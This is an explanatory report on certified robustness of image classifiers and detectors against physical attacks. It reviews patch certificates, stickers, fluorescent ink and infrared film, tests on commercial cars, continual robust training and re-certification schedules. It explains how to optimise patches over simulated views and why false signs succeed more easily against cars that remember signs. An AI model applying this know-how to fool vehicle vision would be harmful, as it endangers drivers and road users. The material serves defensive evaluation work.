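Adding enough noise to certify a distance of 8.7 would leave little of the picture visible. Even if the model classified all 10,000 noisy copies the same way, σ would have to be about 2.7, nearly three times the whole range from black to white. The gap between the certified distance and a sticker's effect also grows with resolution, because a sticker photographed at twice the resolution covers four times as many pixels and can move the image twice as far.

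A patch certificate has the opposite gap. An L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over a 32 by 32 colour image changes each value by about two brightness levels. A smoothing certificate with a radius of 1.16 covers this change, but a patch certificate doesn't, because the change affects every pixel and so can't fit inside a patch smaller than the image. An operator who worries about both kinds of attack needs a certificate for each, and even then has no guarantee against an attacker who uses both at once.

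Patch defences achieve high certified accuracy because their certified set is narrow. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) treats a patch as a special case of a sparse attack, in which the attacker can change a limited number of pixels by any amount. Its certificate relies on the patch's pixels forming one square, and it gave much higher certified accuracy than a certificate for pixels scattered anywhere. Against a 5 by 5 patch on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 60% in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) and 89.1% with PatchCleanser. But an attacker can easily leave a narrow set, for example by adding a second sticker.

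### What falls outside a patch certificate

Xiang and colleagues designed PatchCleanser mainly for one square patch, with a cautious estimate of its size. They show that it can be extended to two patches, or to rectangles of any shape with a given area, but this requires more predictions. With two patches, the defence needs two masks to hide both and two more to test the answer. For the traffic signs, checking every combination of up to four of the 36 masks would take 66,711 predictions, compared with 666 for one patch. The network would also have to recognise a sign with up to 35% of the image hidden.

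The size limit is just as strict. Masks that are 38 pixels wide and start every 19 pixels will hide any patch up to 20 pixels wide, but a 21-pixel patch can be placed so that every mask leaves at least one column of it showing. That column might not fool the classifier in practice, but the proof no longer applies. Some defences fail more abruptly. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) calls the guarantee of PatchGuard, an earlier masking defence, "brittle" because it gives no robustness to patches even slightly larger than planned.

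Attacks that use light can exceed the limit while changing few pixels. A laser line 60 pixels long, crossing a sign at 45 degrees, may be only two or three pixels wide, but the smallest upright square containing it is more than 42 pixels across. A shadow can cover half the sign. The certificates for brightness changes in the previous section don't help here, because they cover one adjustment to the whole image, and a shadow darkens only part of it. However, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Wear and Tear* that attacks using light typically need dim or controlled lighting.

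Irshad and colleagues propose a different attack, AdvWT, that imitates natural damage. A generative network trained on photographs of clean and damaged traffic signs adds cracks, rust, peeling paint and dirt to a picture of a clean sign. The attack then adjusts the damage until a classifier misreads the sign. The damage can spread over the whole sign and change many pixels strongly, so it falls outside a small L2 radius and outside any patch smaller than the sign. Certificates for transformations such as rotation don't cover it either, because a few parameters can't fully describe the damage. A maintenance crew that would remove a sticker might mistake this damage for normal wear.

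AdvWT fooled classifiers on two traffic-sign datasets, in both digital and physical tests. Irshad and colleagues rate it as a more common threat than lasers or shadows because worn signs are everywhere, but this counts ordinary wear, which nobody has optimised against a classifier. Ordinary wear is a distribution shift, and an operator can measure its effect on photographs of real worn signs. Damage chosen to cause a particular error still requires an attacker. Training on AdvWT images is a partial remedy for both problems, since it made classifiers more accurate on signs with real damage.

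### Certified actions for robots

A patch near a robot can affect a long series of decisions, because the robot runs its vision-language-action model many times during a task. Each run takes camera images and a written instruction and returns a short sequence of movements. These movements are continuous quantities, so two differently masked images rarely produce exactly the same ones, and PatchCleanser's test for identical labels would almost always fail. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) replaces that test with a tolerance.

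For each pair of masks, the defence first records how much adding the second mask usually changes the model's movements in runs without an attack. During a new run, it computes the movements with one mask, then adds every mask in turn as a second one. It accepts the movements if no second mask changes them by more than τ times the usual amount for that pair. At least one second mask hides the patch, so accepted movements are always close to those computed with the patch hidden, whatever is printed on it. If no first mask passes, the robot still acts, but without a certificate for that step. A run is certified only if every step passes.

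Lu and colleagues use a separate set of clean runs to choose the threshold τ so that a new clean run passes with a probability of at least 1 − α. They set α to 0.5 in the main experiments, which guarantees only that at least half of clean runs will pass. A smaller α would let more runs pass, but it would also raise τ, so accepted movements could be further from the patch-free ones. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may stop being true when the robot moves to another workbench. The limit on how far a patch can shift accepted movements doesn't depend on that assumption.

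Lu and colleagues can guarantee that the robot completes its task only by also assuming that movements this close to the patch-free ones always lead to success. They therefore report how often the defended robot succeeded and how often it succeeded with a certificate for the whole run. The table shows averages over four sets of simulated tasks.

| Model | Patch attack: success / certified success | Texture attack: success / certified success |
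|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0% / 82.5% | 70.3% / 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% / 94.0% | 78.0% / 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% / 61.8% | 84.0% / 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% / 76.5% | 94.5% / 88.5% |

The texture attack changes the surface of an object instead of adding a patch. The certificate covers the attack as long as the altered surface fits inside the certified square in each camera's view. The altered surface of a larger or closer object could extend beyond the square. A camera on the robot's wrist is especially exposed, because the object looks larger as the arm approaches it.

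These percentages also depend on the attacks that Lu and colleagues ran. A different patch could make a run fail the check at one step and lose its certificate, so the certified rates are not lower bounds for every patch of that size.

The real-world test used π0.5 on a robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. It succeeded in 90% of trials without a patch, and in 40% with a patch and no defence. With the patch and the defence, it succeeded in 60%, but it both succeeded and kept its certificate throughout in only 30%. Each condition had only ten trials, so the defence's gain was two trials and could easily be chance. The true rate of certified success could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

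### Training for new attacks after deployment

When researchers publish a new kind of attack, an operator can train the deployed model against it. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied how to do this without retraining from scratch. They allow the system a higher error rate for a limited time after each new attack appears. By the end of that period, the updated model has to meet a stricter error limit against every attack known by then.

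Continual robust training begins with adversarial training against the attacks known at launch. After that, each new attack triggers a short round of fine-tuning. The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and introduced four attacks in turn: changes with an L2 norm of up to 0.5, slight warping of the image, changes of up to 8 levels to each colour value, and recolouring.

A network trained against L2 changes had 69.7% accuracy under L2 attacks but only 2.1% under warping attacks. Fine-tuning it on each new attack then made it less robust to the previous one. Fine-tuning on warping alone raised accuracy under warping to 54.5% but reduced accuracy under L2 attacks to 45.5%. The next round, on changes to every colour value, reduced accuracy under warping to 11.2%.

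Dai and colleagues reduce forgetting by adding a training penalty for how far an attack can move the network's scores from those for the clean image. They prove that the gap between a network's average losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the scores, plus a term for sampling error. This limit explains why the penalty might help with an attack that wasn't used in training, but it gives no guarantee for such an attack, because it depends on how far that attack can move the scores, which wasn't measured during training.

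With the penalty, fine-tuning on warping alone reduced accuracy under L2 attacks only from 69.8% to 62.2%. Mixing earlier attacks into each round helped further. The table compares fine-tuning on only the newest attack with fine-tuning that uses both remedies. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

| Method and latest attack added | L2 | Warping | Every colour value | Recolouring | All four |
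|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only: L2 (initial training) | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| + warping | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| + every colour value | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
| + recolouring | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |
| Penalty and earlier attacks: L2 (initial training) | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% |
| + warping | 59.2% | 65.1% | 15.4% | 63.3% | 15.3% |
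| + every colour value | 68.0% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 72.2% | 35.5% |
| + recolouring | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% |

Most of the improvement in the last column came from using the penalty in the initial training, before the network had been exposed to any of the other three attacks. Three rounds of fine-tuning then added less than four points. The first round halved the score, because training on warping made the network much weaker against changes to every colour value. An operator who tested only the two attacks known at that stage would have missed the drop.

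All four stages with both remedies took 26.9 hours, compared with 61.1 hours for training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image. The network trained from scratch did slightly better against all four attacks together, at 37.4%. Training from scratch with one attack picked at random for each batch of images took 13.2 hours and reached 30.8%. The advantage of continual training is therefore that each update took only about three hours. On the study's two other datasets, training from scratch gave better results.

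Nobody can train a network in advance for every attack. Dai and colleagues tested networks, each trained against a single attack, on 12 types of attack, and the networks correctly classified only 0.1% to 8.4% of images under all 12. With ten classes of equal size, always giving the same label would score 10%. All these results measure robustness by testing, so a better search for adversarial images could lower them further. After each round of fine-tuning, any certificate for the earlier network also no longer applies, even if the update fixes the problem that prompted it.

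## How long physical attacks keep working

An attack from outside the certified set endangers a system only while the attack works. To last, a physical attack such as a sticker on a road sign must stay intact and attached, work from many viewpoints and in changing light, fool a car throughout its approach, and still work after the car's vision model is updated. Researchers have studied viewpoints in detail but have hardly studied how stickers and other attack objects age.

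### Survival of the object

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ITPATCH*, painted traffic signs with fluorescent ink, which is transparent until an ultraviolet lamp makes it glow. The attacker chooses the colours, sizes and positions of the painted circles so that the glowing sign fools a recognition model. Air and moisture slowly make the ink visible even with the lamp off, and Yuan and colleagues tracked its visibility for up to five days. On a scale from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid colour), the unlit ink stayed at or below 0.1, which they judge too faint for passing drivers or cameras to notice.

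They measured how long the attack stays hidden, but did not report whether five-day-old ink still glowed brightly enough to fool a model. The lamp may be weaker than the ink. In the road tests it stood two metres from the sign, because air absorbs and scatters ultraviolet light. The attack ends when somebody removes the lamp or it loses power.

The other test of how long an attack keeps working lasted an hour. In *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) hid two real cars from a thermal-image detector using stickers made of aluminium film 0.08 millimetres thick. At the same temperature, aluminium gives off far less heat radiation than a car's bodywork, so the film creates a pattern that only a thermal camera sees. The detector missed the cars in 91.5% of images with the engines running, and in 88.4% after the engines had been off for an hour. Randomly shaped stickers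 of the same film hid the cars in about 6% of images in both conditions, so the optimised shapes caused nearly all of the effect.

The small drop is consistent with the contrast between film and bodywork fading as the car cools. An hour is long enough to show that the attack doesn't need a running engine, but not to measure the effects of rain, dirt or peeling edges.

Neither study measured how well an attack object works after the first few days of sun and rain, and neither did any of the patch tests below. The attacks may not fade quickly, because an attacker can print on vinyl made for years of outdoor use.

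### Optimising over many simulated views

A patch optimised on a single photograph often fails on a second one taken a step to the side. Attackers reduce this problem with expectation over transformation, a method that optimises the patch over many simulated views at once. In each round, the program pastes the current patch into photographs under random changes, such as rotation, shrinking, tilting or dimming. It runs the model on the results and calculates how each colour value in the patch should change to increase the model's average error. It then adjusts the patch and draws new random changes. In symbols, it searches for the patch δ that maximises

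E[loss(f(A(δ, x, t)), y)],

where A pastes the patch into photograph x under transformation t, f is the model, y is the right answer, and E is the average over photographs and transformations. To hide an object or force one particular wrong label, the attacker changes the loss and keeps the rest of the procedure.

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured how much it helps to simulate different views while optimising a patch. They built 3D models of real scenes from ordinary photographs, fixed a patch to an object in each scene and rendered the result from more than 2,000 viewpoints. Patches optimised without simulated views worked from almost none of these viewpoints. Mild simulated transformations helped a little, and strong ones greatly widened the range of distances and angles at which the patch worked. Even stronger transformations brought no consistent further gain.

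Optimising patches over geometric changes such as rotation, scaling and perspective gave most of the benefit. Patches optimised only over blur, noise and image compression were nearly useless from most viewpoints. Limiting patches to printable colours or smoother patterns barely changed their working range. Larger patches worked more often but still failed at unfavourable distances and angles.

### Printed patches and their simulations

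To check the renderings against real photographs, Yuan and Zhang printed patches for seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book. Each patch was designed to make a classifier give one chosen wrong label, and the printed patches succeeded in 45% of photographs overall. The table compares these results with two predictions. One comes from the flat overlay, which distorts the patch to match the viewpoint and pastes it into the picture, as most digital evaluations do.

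| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Flat overlay | Rendered scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
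| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |

The overlay predicted a 60% success rate for patches seen up close at a steep angle, but the printed patches almost never worked there. The printed patches worked best at steep angles from one to three metres away, so a steep angle alone doesn't make a patch fail.

Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% agreement between the rendered scenes and reality, but that figure compares only the overall averages, 46.0% and 45.3%, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. The flat overlay scores 93.5% on the same measure, despite a 60-point error in one row. Beyond three metres, where a car first has to read a sign, the renderings overestimate success by 15 to 17 points. Yuan and Zhang therefore rely mainly on results from near and medium distances. Their rendered driving scenes still suggest that a patch's working range is lopsided, because a car sees a roadside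 sign from one side and at a changing angle.

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested patches printed on ordinary paper in a room with a controllable lamp. The main patch was designed to stop a detector from recognising anything in the scene. It still worked when they tilted it by up to about 40 degrees, but not when they turned it in its own plane by more than 20 degrees, even though they had included rotation when optimising it. A sticker that comes loose at one corner and hangs crooked could stop working because of the rotation alone.

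Schack and colleagues then fixed the camera's exposure and raised the light. Once parts of the image turned pure white, the detector performed as well as it did without the patch. Dimming the light made little difference. When they changed the brightness digitally instead, the patch kept its full effect at every level, so the simulation did not reproduce the patch's failure. Automatic exposure would prevent some of this overexposure and so reduce the protection it gives against the patch.

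In one comparison, the patch was also much weaker under a real coloured lamp than in the closest digital imitation. The detector's mean average precision, a score that rises with the number of correct detections, was 0.40 under the lamp and 0.14 in the imitation. A sticker changes colour as it fades, so a digital fading test could be wrong by a similar amount. These tests took place indoors in dim light, at no more than 61 lux, the unit for light falling on a surface.

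The fluorescent ink attack's success can vary with the time of day because it works less well in brighter light. It hid signs from one common detector in 92% of video frames at 200 lux, but in only 31% at 3,000 lux. When the ink was used to make the same detector see a stop sign on a blank board, success fell only from 98% to 90%. Yuan and colleagues used video from a Tesla's cameras but analysed it with research models on a separate computer, so these rates don't describe the car's own software.

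The patch position that works best in simulation may not work best outdoors. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared patches that hide cars from overhead cameras. In digital tests, patterned strips on the ground around the car lowered the detector's confidence by 86% on average, compared with 73% for a patch on the roof. Outdoors, seen from about 40 metres up, the roof patches did better, cutting confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level, while the ground strips cut it to 43% in one test and 75% in another. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch stays aligned with the car, while small placement errors make the strips less effective. Their table of outdoor results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may be older than the paper.

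Woo and Lee also conclude that adding simulated rain, fog and snow to the optimisation doesn't improve a patch, but their data are less clear. Patches optimised with weather lowered the detector's confidence less, but they lowered its mean average precision slightly more in all six comparisons. For the roof patch in simulated weather, mean average precision was 6.4% with weather training and 7.1% without. They did not report an outdoor comparison in real rain or fog, so these results don't establish whether weather training makes a patch last longer.

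### Attacks on cars as sold

A car photographs a sign many times as it approaches, so an attack with a high success rate per photograph may still not fool the car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested this with four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They listed five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but did not reveal which one they had not tested. Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, with one car doing both, so there were five functions to attack.

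Wang and colleagues rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to hide signs: RP₂ from 2018, SIB from 2019 and FTE from 2022. They had no access to the cars' software, so they optimised each attack against two public detectors and relied on it transferring to the cars. They tested 30 combinations of attack, detector and car function, driving past the sign three times for each. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

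Two combinations worked on all three drives, and the other 28 never worked. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, but no attack worked against that car's speed-limit recognition. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transfer between research models. The attacks also ranked differently on the cars than in those papers. FTE had the highest published rate, at 89.8%, but fooled none of the cars, while RP₂ had the lowest, at 18.9%, and produced one of the two successes.

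Three drives are too few to establish any single success rate. At 95% confidence, three successes are compatible with a true rate as low as about 37%, and three failures with one as high as about 63%. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results represent at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that estimate counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of them. The evidence does show that an attack can be reliable against one function of one car and useless against most others.

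### Cars that remember a sign

Part of the reason may be a design that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. A car with this design stores a sign and its location until it has passed that location, whereas ordinary object tracking usually drops a hidden object within about three seconds. To test for the design, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars acted in every trial as if the sign were still there.

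Memory makes hiding a sign much harder. The attacker has to prevent recognition at every moment when the car could register the sign, because a single correct reading stays in memory. Suppose there are 20 such moments and the attack works at each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. It then hides the sign for the whole approach with a probability of

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

An attack that works on 90% of individual frames would therefore fail on 88% of approaches. Making the car see a false sign is easier, because one success is enough and memory then preserves the error. A false sign with only a 10% chance of fooling the car at each of the 20 moments has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of fooling it at least once.

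Wang and colleagues use the same reasoning to estimate success on the road. Let d be the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v its speed and t the shortest view it needs to memorise a sign. The car then has m = d/(vt) chances. They divide the distance into n equal stretches and measure the share of frames, fᵢ, in which the attack works in each. For hiding, the estimate is the product of all the terms

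fᵢ^(m/n).

For a false sign, it is 1 minus the product of the terms (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n).

They applied the hiding formula to printed stop-sign attacks, which they measured outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The table shows each attack's result on the model it was designed to fool and its average result on six other detectors.

| Attack | Target model: frames | Target model: whole approach | Other detectors: frames | Other detectors: whole approach |
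|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP₂ shows how one weak stretch can ruin an attack. It hid the sign in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the car had a good chance to read the sign before passing it. (RP₂ and FTE do better over a whole approach against the other detectors than against their own targets. Those figures are averages, and a few detectors that were fooled at nearly every distance could raise them.)

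The estimates depend heavily on t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows exactly. The shortest display in the test lasted one second, and that was enough for all three cars with memory, so they need at most one second. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged their estimates over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds. For SIB at 25 miles per hour, the formula gives 66% if the car needs a full second and about 1.5% if it needs a tenth of a second. The 45.1% in the table averages such cases and may not describe any actual car.

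The SIB study's own attack for creating false signs had an estimated success rate over a whole approach of 88% against its target model and 64% against the other detectors. It was less successful per frame than the study's hiding attack, but more successful over a whole approach when the car had memory.

The direction of this result is certain, because an attack that works at every moment also works at one or more. The sizes are less certain because real frames are not independent. Frames taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, so a patch that fools the model in one will probably fool it in the next. If the outcomes at all 20 moments were always the same, the 90% attack would hide the sign throughout 90% of approaches. If it instead always worked at 18 moments and always failed at the other two, perhaps because the patch is weak at close range, its average would still be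 90%, but it would never hide the sign for a whole approach. With only a per-frame average of 90% to go on, the share of approaches in which the sign stays hidden throughout could be anywhere from 0 to 90%.

Memory also can't fully explain why attacks failed on real cars. The one car without it resisted all six stop-sign attacks, while the car fooled by two of them had it. Speed may have mattered too. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 miles per hour in a rooftop car park, which gave the cars five times as long to detect each sign as they would have had at 25. By their formula, hiding attacks would work better at road speed and false signs somewhat worse.

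If a car stores the signs it detects, one correct reading during the approach defeats an attack that hides a sign, so a certificate that covers only some frames can still be valuable. Protecting against false signs is harder because the system has to resist the attack in every frame.

### Old attacks and new models

A printed sticker stays the same while the cars that pass it receive new software. Most evidence on whether it would still work comes from testing attacks designed for one model on others that exist at the same time. The infrared stickers, designed for one detector, hid the simulated car from six others in 73% to 96% of views. Some of those detectors often missed the car even without stickers. One missed it in 25% of views without stickers, 50% with random shapes and 87% with the optimised stickers, so the optimised design accounted for only about 37 percentage points. Ink patterns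 designed for one sign classifier fooled others in 69% to 95% of digital tests, but the classifiers were trained on the same collections of sign photographs. A manufacturer's next model may have much less in common with its last one than these classifiers had with each other.

FTE's 2022 paper reported fooling a commercial car, and two years later the rebuilt attack fooled none of the four cars that Wang and colleagues tested. The 2022 paper did not identify its car, so the difference may have nothing to do with the attack's age. Wang and colleagues also had to rebuild all three attacks because none of the code was public.

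Radiya-Dixit and colleagues studied the effect of time more directly in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). Attacks built for older ImageNet models almost stopped working on newer ones, though new attacks still fooled them. The paper is about people who alter their photographs to defeat face recognition. Once a company has collected a photograph, its owner can't change the alteration, but the company can wait for a better model.

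A person who puts a sticker on a road sign is less constrained, because they can come back with another. Once they had the design, Zhu and colleagues needed about 13 minutes and 20 US cents to make each infrared sticker. Applying RP₂, a method from 2018, to a more recent public detector produced a new sticker that hid a stop sign from a recent car on all three drives.

An old attack can therefore fail on a new model while the weakness it exploited remains. The failed attack no longer sets an upper limit on d*, the size of the smallest harmful change, but d* may be as small as before, or smaller. If an operator tries a collection of old attack stickers after every update, any sticker that still works proves that the new model is vulnerable. If they all fail, the operator still needs new attacks designed for that model, or a new or carried-over certificate, to learn whether it is more robust.

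### An invented example of exposure

Even a weak sticker can cause many errors if it stays up. Imagine one at a junction that 5,000 cars pass every day, and suppose it makes a car misread the sign on 0.1% of passes. Over 30 days, the expected number of errors is

5,000 × 0.001 × 30 = 150.

These numbers are invented, and an error here means a misread sign, which may not lead to a crash. Researchers who tested the sticker on three drives, like those in the commercial study, would see no errors 99.7% of the time and would score the sticker as a complete failure. If a maintenance crew removed the sticker after two days, the expected number of errors would fall to 10. If a software update on day 15 made every car immune to it, the expected number would be 75, though a new sticker designed for the updated software could cause more.

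The expected number of errors is the same whether or not they are independent, but their pattern could differ greatly. They might be spread over all the cars, or they might all come from one car model that makes up 0.1% of the traffic and misreads the sign every time. A driver who commutes through the junction in that model would then experience the error every day.

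## How to set a re-certification schedule

If a sticker starts to fool cars after a software update, it keeps causing errors until someone checks the new software or removes the sticker. An operator can schedule these checks at fixed intervals, after events such as an update or a newly published attack, or when a monitoring system raises an alarm. These schedules guard against different ways that a past certificate can stop being good evidence of present robustness.

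| Premise | Fixed interval | Events | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The proof covers the computation that runs | Finds overlooked changes at the next check | New chip, software library or batch size | Stored images get different scores |
| 2. The model has not changed | Finds overlooked changes at the next check | Every update, before release | Weights no longer match their recorded fingerprint |
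| 3. Images and right answers are as before | Finds slow changes, if the check uses fresh images | New camera, region or sign design | Fewer labelled live images pass certification |
| 4. Attacks lie in the certified set | Only if the check reconsiders the set | A new kind of attack | Little warning before an attack |
| 5. No attack is stronger than the tests | Only if the check includes new attacks | A stronger attack | Little warning before an attack |

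Re-certifying at a fixed interval does not cover premises 4 and 5 if each check repeats the old procedure. An operator who certifies the same model against the same patch size every quarter will get the same result each time, even after attackers have switched to lasers.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives a longer list of events, including sensor recalibration, changes to a network or cloud service, incidents and newly discovered hazards. It recommends matching the amount of testing to the change. A minor change may need only a few targeted tests, while a change to core behaviour may need a new evaluation of the whole system.

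But small updates can add up. Usama and Qadir applied four successive updates to two language models and counted changed decisions outside the areas the updates were meant to affect. After the fourth update, 19% of those decisions differed from the original's in one model and 41% in the other. With the training term that ties new decisions to old ones, the figures were about 4% and 6%. An operator who compares each version only with the previous one could approve every update without noticing how much the model has changed in total.

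### The best fixed interval

Suppose a full check costs c, certificates lapse r times a year on average, and relying on a lapsed certificate causes an expected loss of L per year. If the operator checks every T years, the checks cost c/T a year. A lapse is equally likely at any moment between two checks, so on average it lasts T/2 before the operator finds it. The yearly cost is therefore about

c/T + LrT/2.

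Setting the derivative, −c/T² + Lr/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2c/(rL)).

Take invented figures of $50,000 for a check, one lapse every two years (r = 0.5) and a loss of $2 million a year. Then T is √0.1, or 0.316 years, which is about 3.8 months. At this interval the checks and the lapses each cost about $158,000 a year, $316,000 in total, and the certificate is out of date about 8% of the time. (The formula slightly overcounts because a certificate that has already lapsed can't lapse again before the next check. Correcting for this gives 4.0 months.)

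Because the best interval depends on the square root of r, a bad estimate of r does limited damage to the schedule. If certificates really lapse twice a year, the best interval is 1.9 months, and an operator who keeps to 3.8 months pays 25% more than necessary. But the operator's total cost rises from $316,000 to about $790,000, so a wrong r affects the budget much more than the schedule.

The rate r is very hard to estimate for a single system. If an operator has checked thoroughly for two years and found no lapse, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 a year at 95% confidence, which would call for a check every 2.2 months. It could also be close to zero, in which case hardly any check would be worthwhile.

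L is no easier to estimate. A lapsed certificate harms nobody until an attack or a failure occurs, and the harm may not start at full strength. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) measured how a stale guarantee fails in a different setting, where a predictive model is licensed to replace real experiments on neural network designs. As the designs drifted away from those the licence covered, the failure rate rose gradually, and it crossed the permitted ceiling only when the distance between the old and new distributions reached about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theoretical worst-case bound was already useless at 0.03. Since nobody can observe this distance in practice and renewal costs little in that setting, the study advises treating a licence as void after any drift and renewing it. A camera operator can't follow that advice literally at $50,000 a check. The sudden collapse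 of digit classifiers under slightly more noise is also a reason not to count on a gradual decline.

An operator could try to replace the guessed r with a deadline calculated from the system's own drift. *Certified World Models as Sensing Clocks* (2026) does this for systems that predict their surroundings between observations. The system uses its predictions until their certified error reaches a tolerance, then takes a new observation. Rates from theory alone overstated the usable period by roughly a factor of ten, so the method depends mainly on drift measured in runs of the system. Nobody has published comparable drift measurements for the certified robustness of cameras.

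### Lapses that do not come at random

The formula treats every day as equally risky, but the risk is concentrated on days when software is updated or an attack is published. Suppose the same 0.5 lapses a year all come from four software updates, each with a one-in-eight chance of invalidating the robustness claim. Checking every update before release costs $200,000 a year and, if the check is reliable, prevents any exposure. The best fixed interval costs $316,000 a year and still leaves the fleet exposed for an average of nearly two months after each bad update.

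An attacker who knows the inspection dates can put up a new sticker the day after a check, so it stays up for the whole interval T instead of an average of T/2. The yearly cost becomes c/T + LrT, the best interval shortens to 2.7 months, and the total rises to about $447,000. Keeping the dates secret restores the average of T/2, as long as outsiders can't tell when a check has taken place.

If the operator takes a month to fix a lapse after discovering it, the expected annual loss rises by rL/12, or about $83,000. This doesn't change the best interval, because the repair delay doesn't depend on how often the operator checks. Spending on faster repairs may therefore reduce the loss more than spending on extra checks.

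### Exponential decay and random audits

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* proposes multiplying a trading agent's certified robustness score by e^(−λt) after a time t. The agent keeps its permissions until the reduced score falls to a threshold, and then it must pass a new audit.

This rule sets an expiry date. A score R falls to the threshold θ after ln(R/θ)/λ. If scores halve every year and the threshold is 0.6, a score of 0.8 expires after 5.0 months and a score of 0.9 after 7.0 months. The proposal therefore amounts to a fixed interval that is longer for agents whose scores start further above the threshold, which is reasonable whatever the shape of the decay curve.

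The curve's slope is −λe^(−λt), so the decay is fastest at t = 0, not "initially slow" as the paper describes it. On this curve, a score that halves in a year loses 16% of its original value in the first three months and 9% in the last three. A curve that does start slowly, such as 2^(−t²) with t in years, would lose 4% and 18% over the same periods.

No vision data support either curve, and the changes in robustness that researchers have measured are often abrupt, occurring after retraining or when noise reaches a certain density. According to the paper, its own system still needs empirical validation.

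If lapses occur at a constant rate r, the exponential e^(−rt) makes sense only as the probability that a certificate still applies at time t. With r = 0.5 per year, that probability is 61% after a year. Multiplying a certified accuracy by it makes little sense. A system certified at 60% would get a score of 36%, which describes neither a system that is still as good as certified nor one whose certificate has lapsed.

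The proposal adds random audits. At each time step, the chance of an audit is 1 − e^(−μt), where t is now the time since the last audit. The chance starts near zero and grows, so an agent that has just passed an audit is unlikely to face another soon. With daily steps and μ = 0.001 per day, the chance of an audit in the first week is only 3%, and half the gaps between audits are longer than about 37 days. Applying the same formula every hour shortens the typical gap to about eight days, so anyone who adopts it has to set the step length first.

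Random audits prevent preparation, such as a vendor installing the certified version for the day of the inspection, but they do not reduce the average delay in finding a lapse. If audits come at a constant random rate, once every T on average, the expected wait from any moment to the next audit is T. With regular audits every T, the wait is also T if an attacker strikes just after a check, but it averages T/2 for accidental lapses. Preventing preparation matters when the party under audit controls the system, as the trading agents do. An operator that checks its own cameras gains more from regular intervals and undisclosed dates.

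### How many images a check needs

A check on fresh images has to distinguish a real fall in certified accuracy from bad luck in the sample. Suppose the certified accuracy used to be p₀ and has fallen to p₁. A test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and detects the fall 80% of the time, needs about

n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

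labelled images. The table applies this to the traffic-sign network with 60% certified accuracy, whose masking check takes 666 predictions per image.

| Certified accuracy falls from 60% to | Labelled images | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 100,000 |
| 55% | 600 | 400,000 |
| 58% | 3,730 | 2.5 million |

These numbers are calculated as if the original 60% were exact. It was estimated from 2,000 images, and allowing for that uncertainty raises the number of images required from 600 to about 860. Cohen and colleagues estimated certified accuracy on ImageNet from 500 images. An operator who used that many for each measurement would miss a fall from 60% to 55% about half the time.

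The images also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange with fixed cameras. Ten frames from one camera may all show the same sign in the same light. If results from the same camera have a correlation of 0.5, then 600 frames from 60 cameras give about as much information as 110 independent frames.

Labelling costs more than computation if a label costs 50 cents and a graphics card costs $3 an hour and makes 1,000 predictions a second. At those rates, labelling 600 images costs $300, while the 400,000 model runs take about seven minutes and cost 33 cents. Even randomized smoothing, at the 110 seconds per image that *RRISE* quotes for ImageNet, would take 18 hours and cost about $55.

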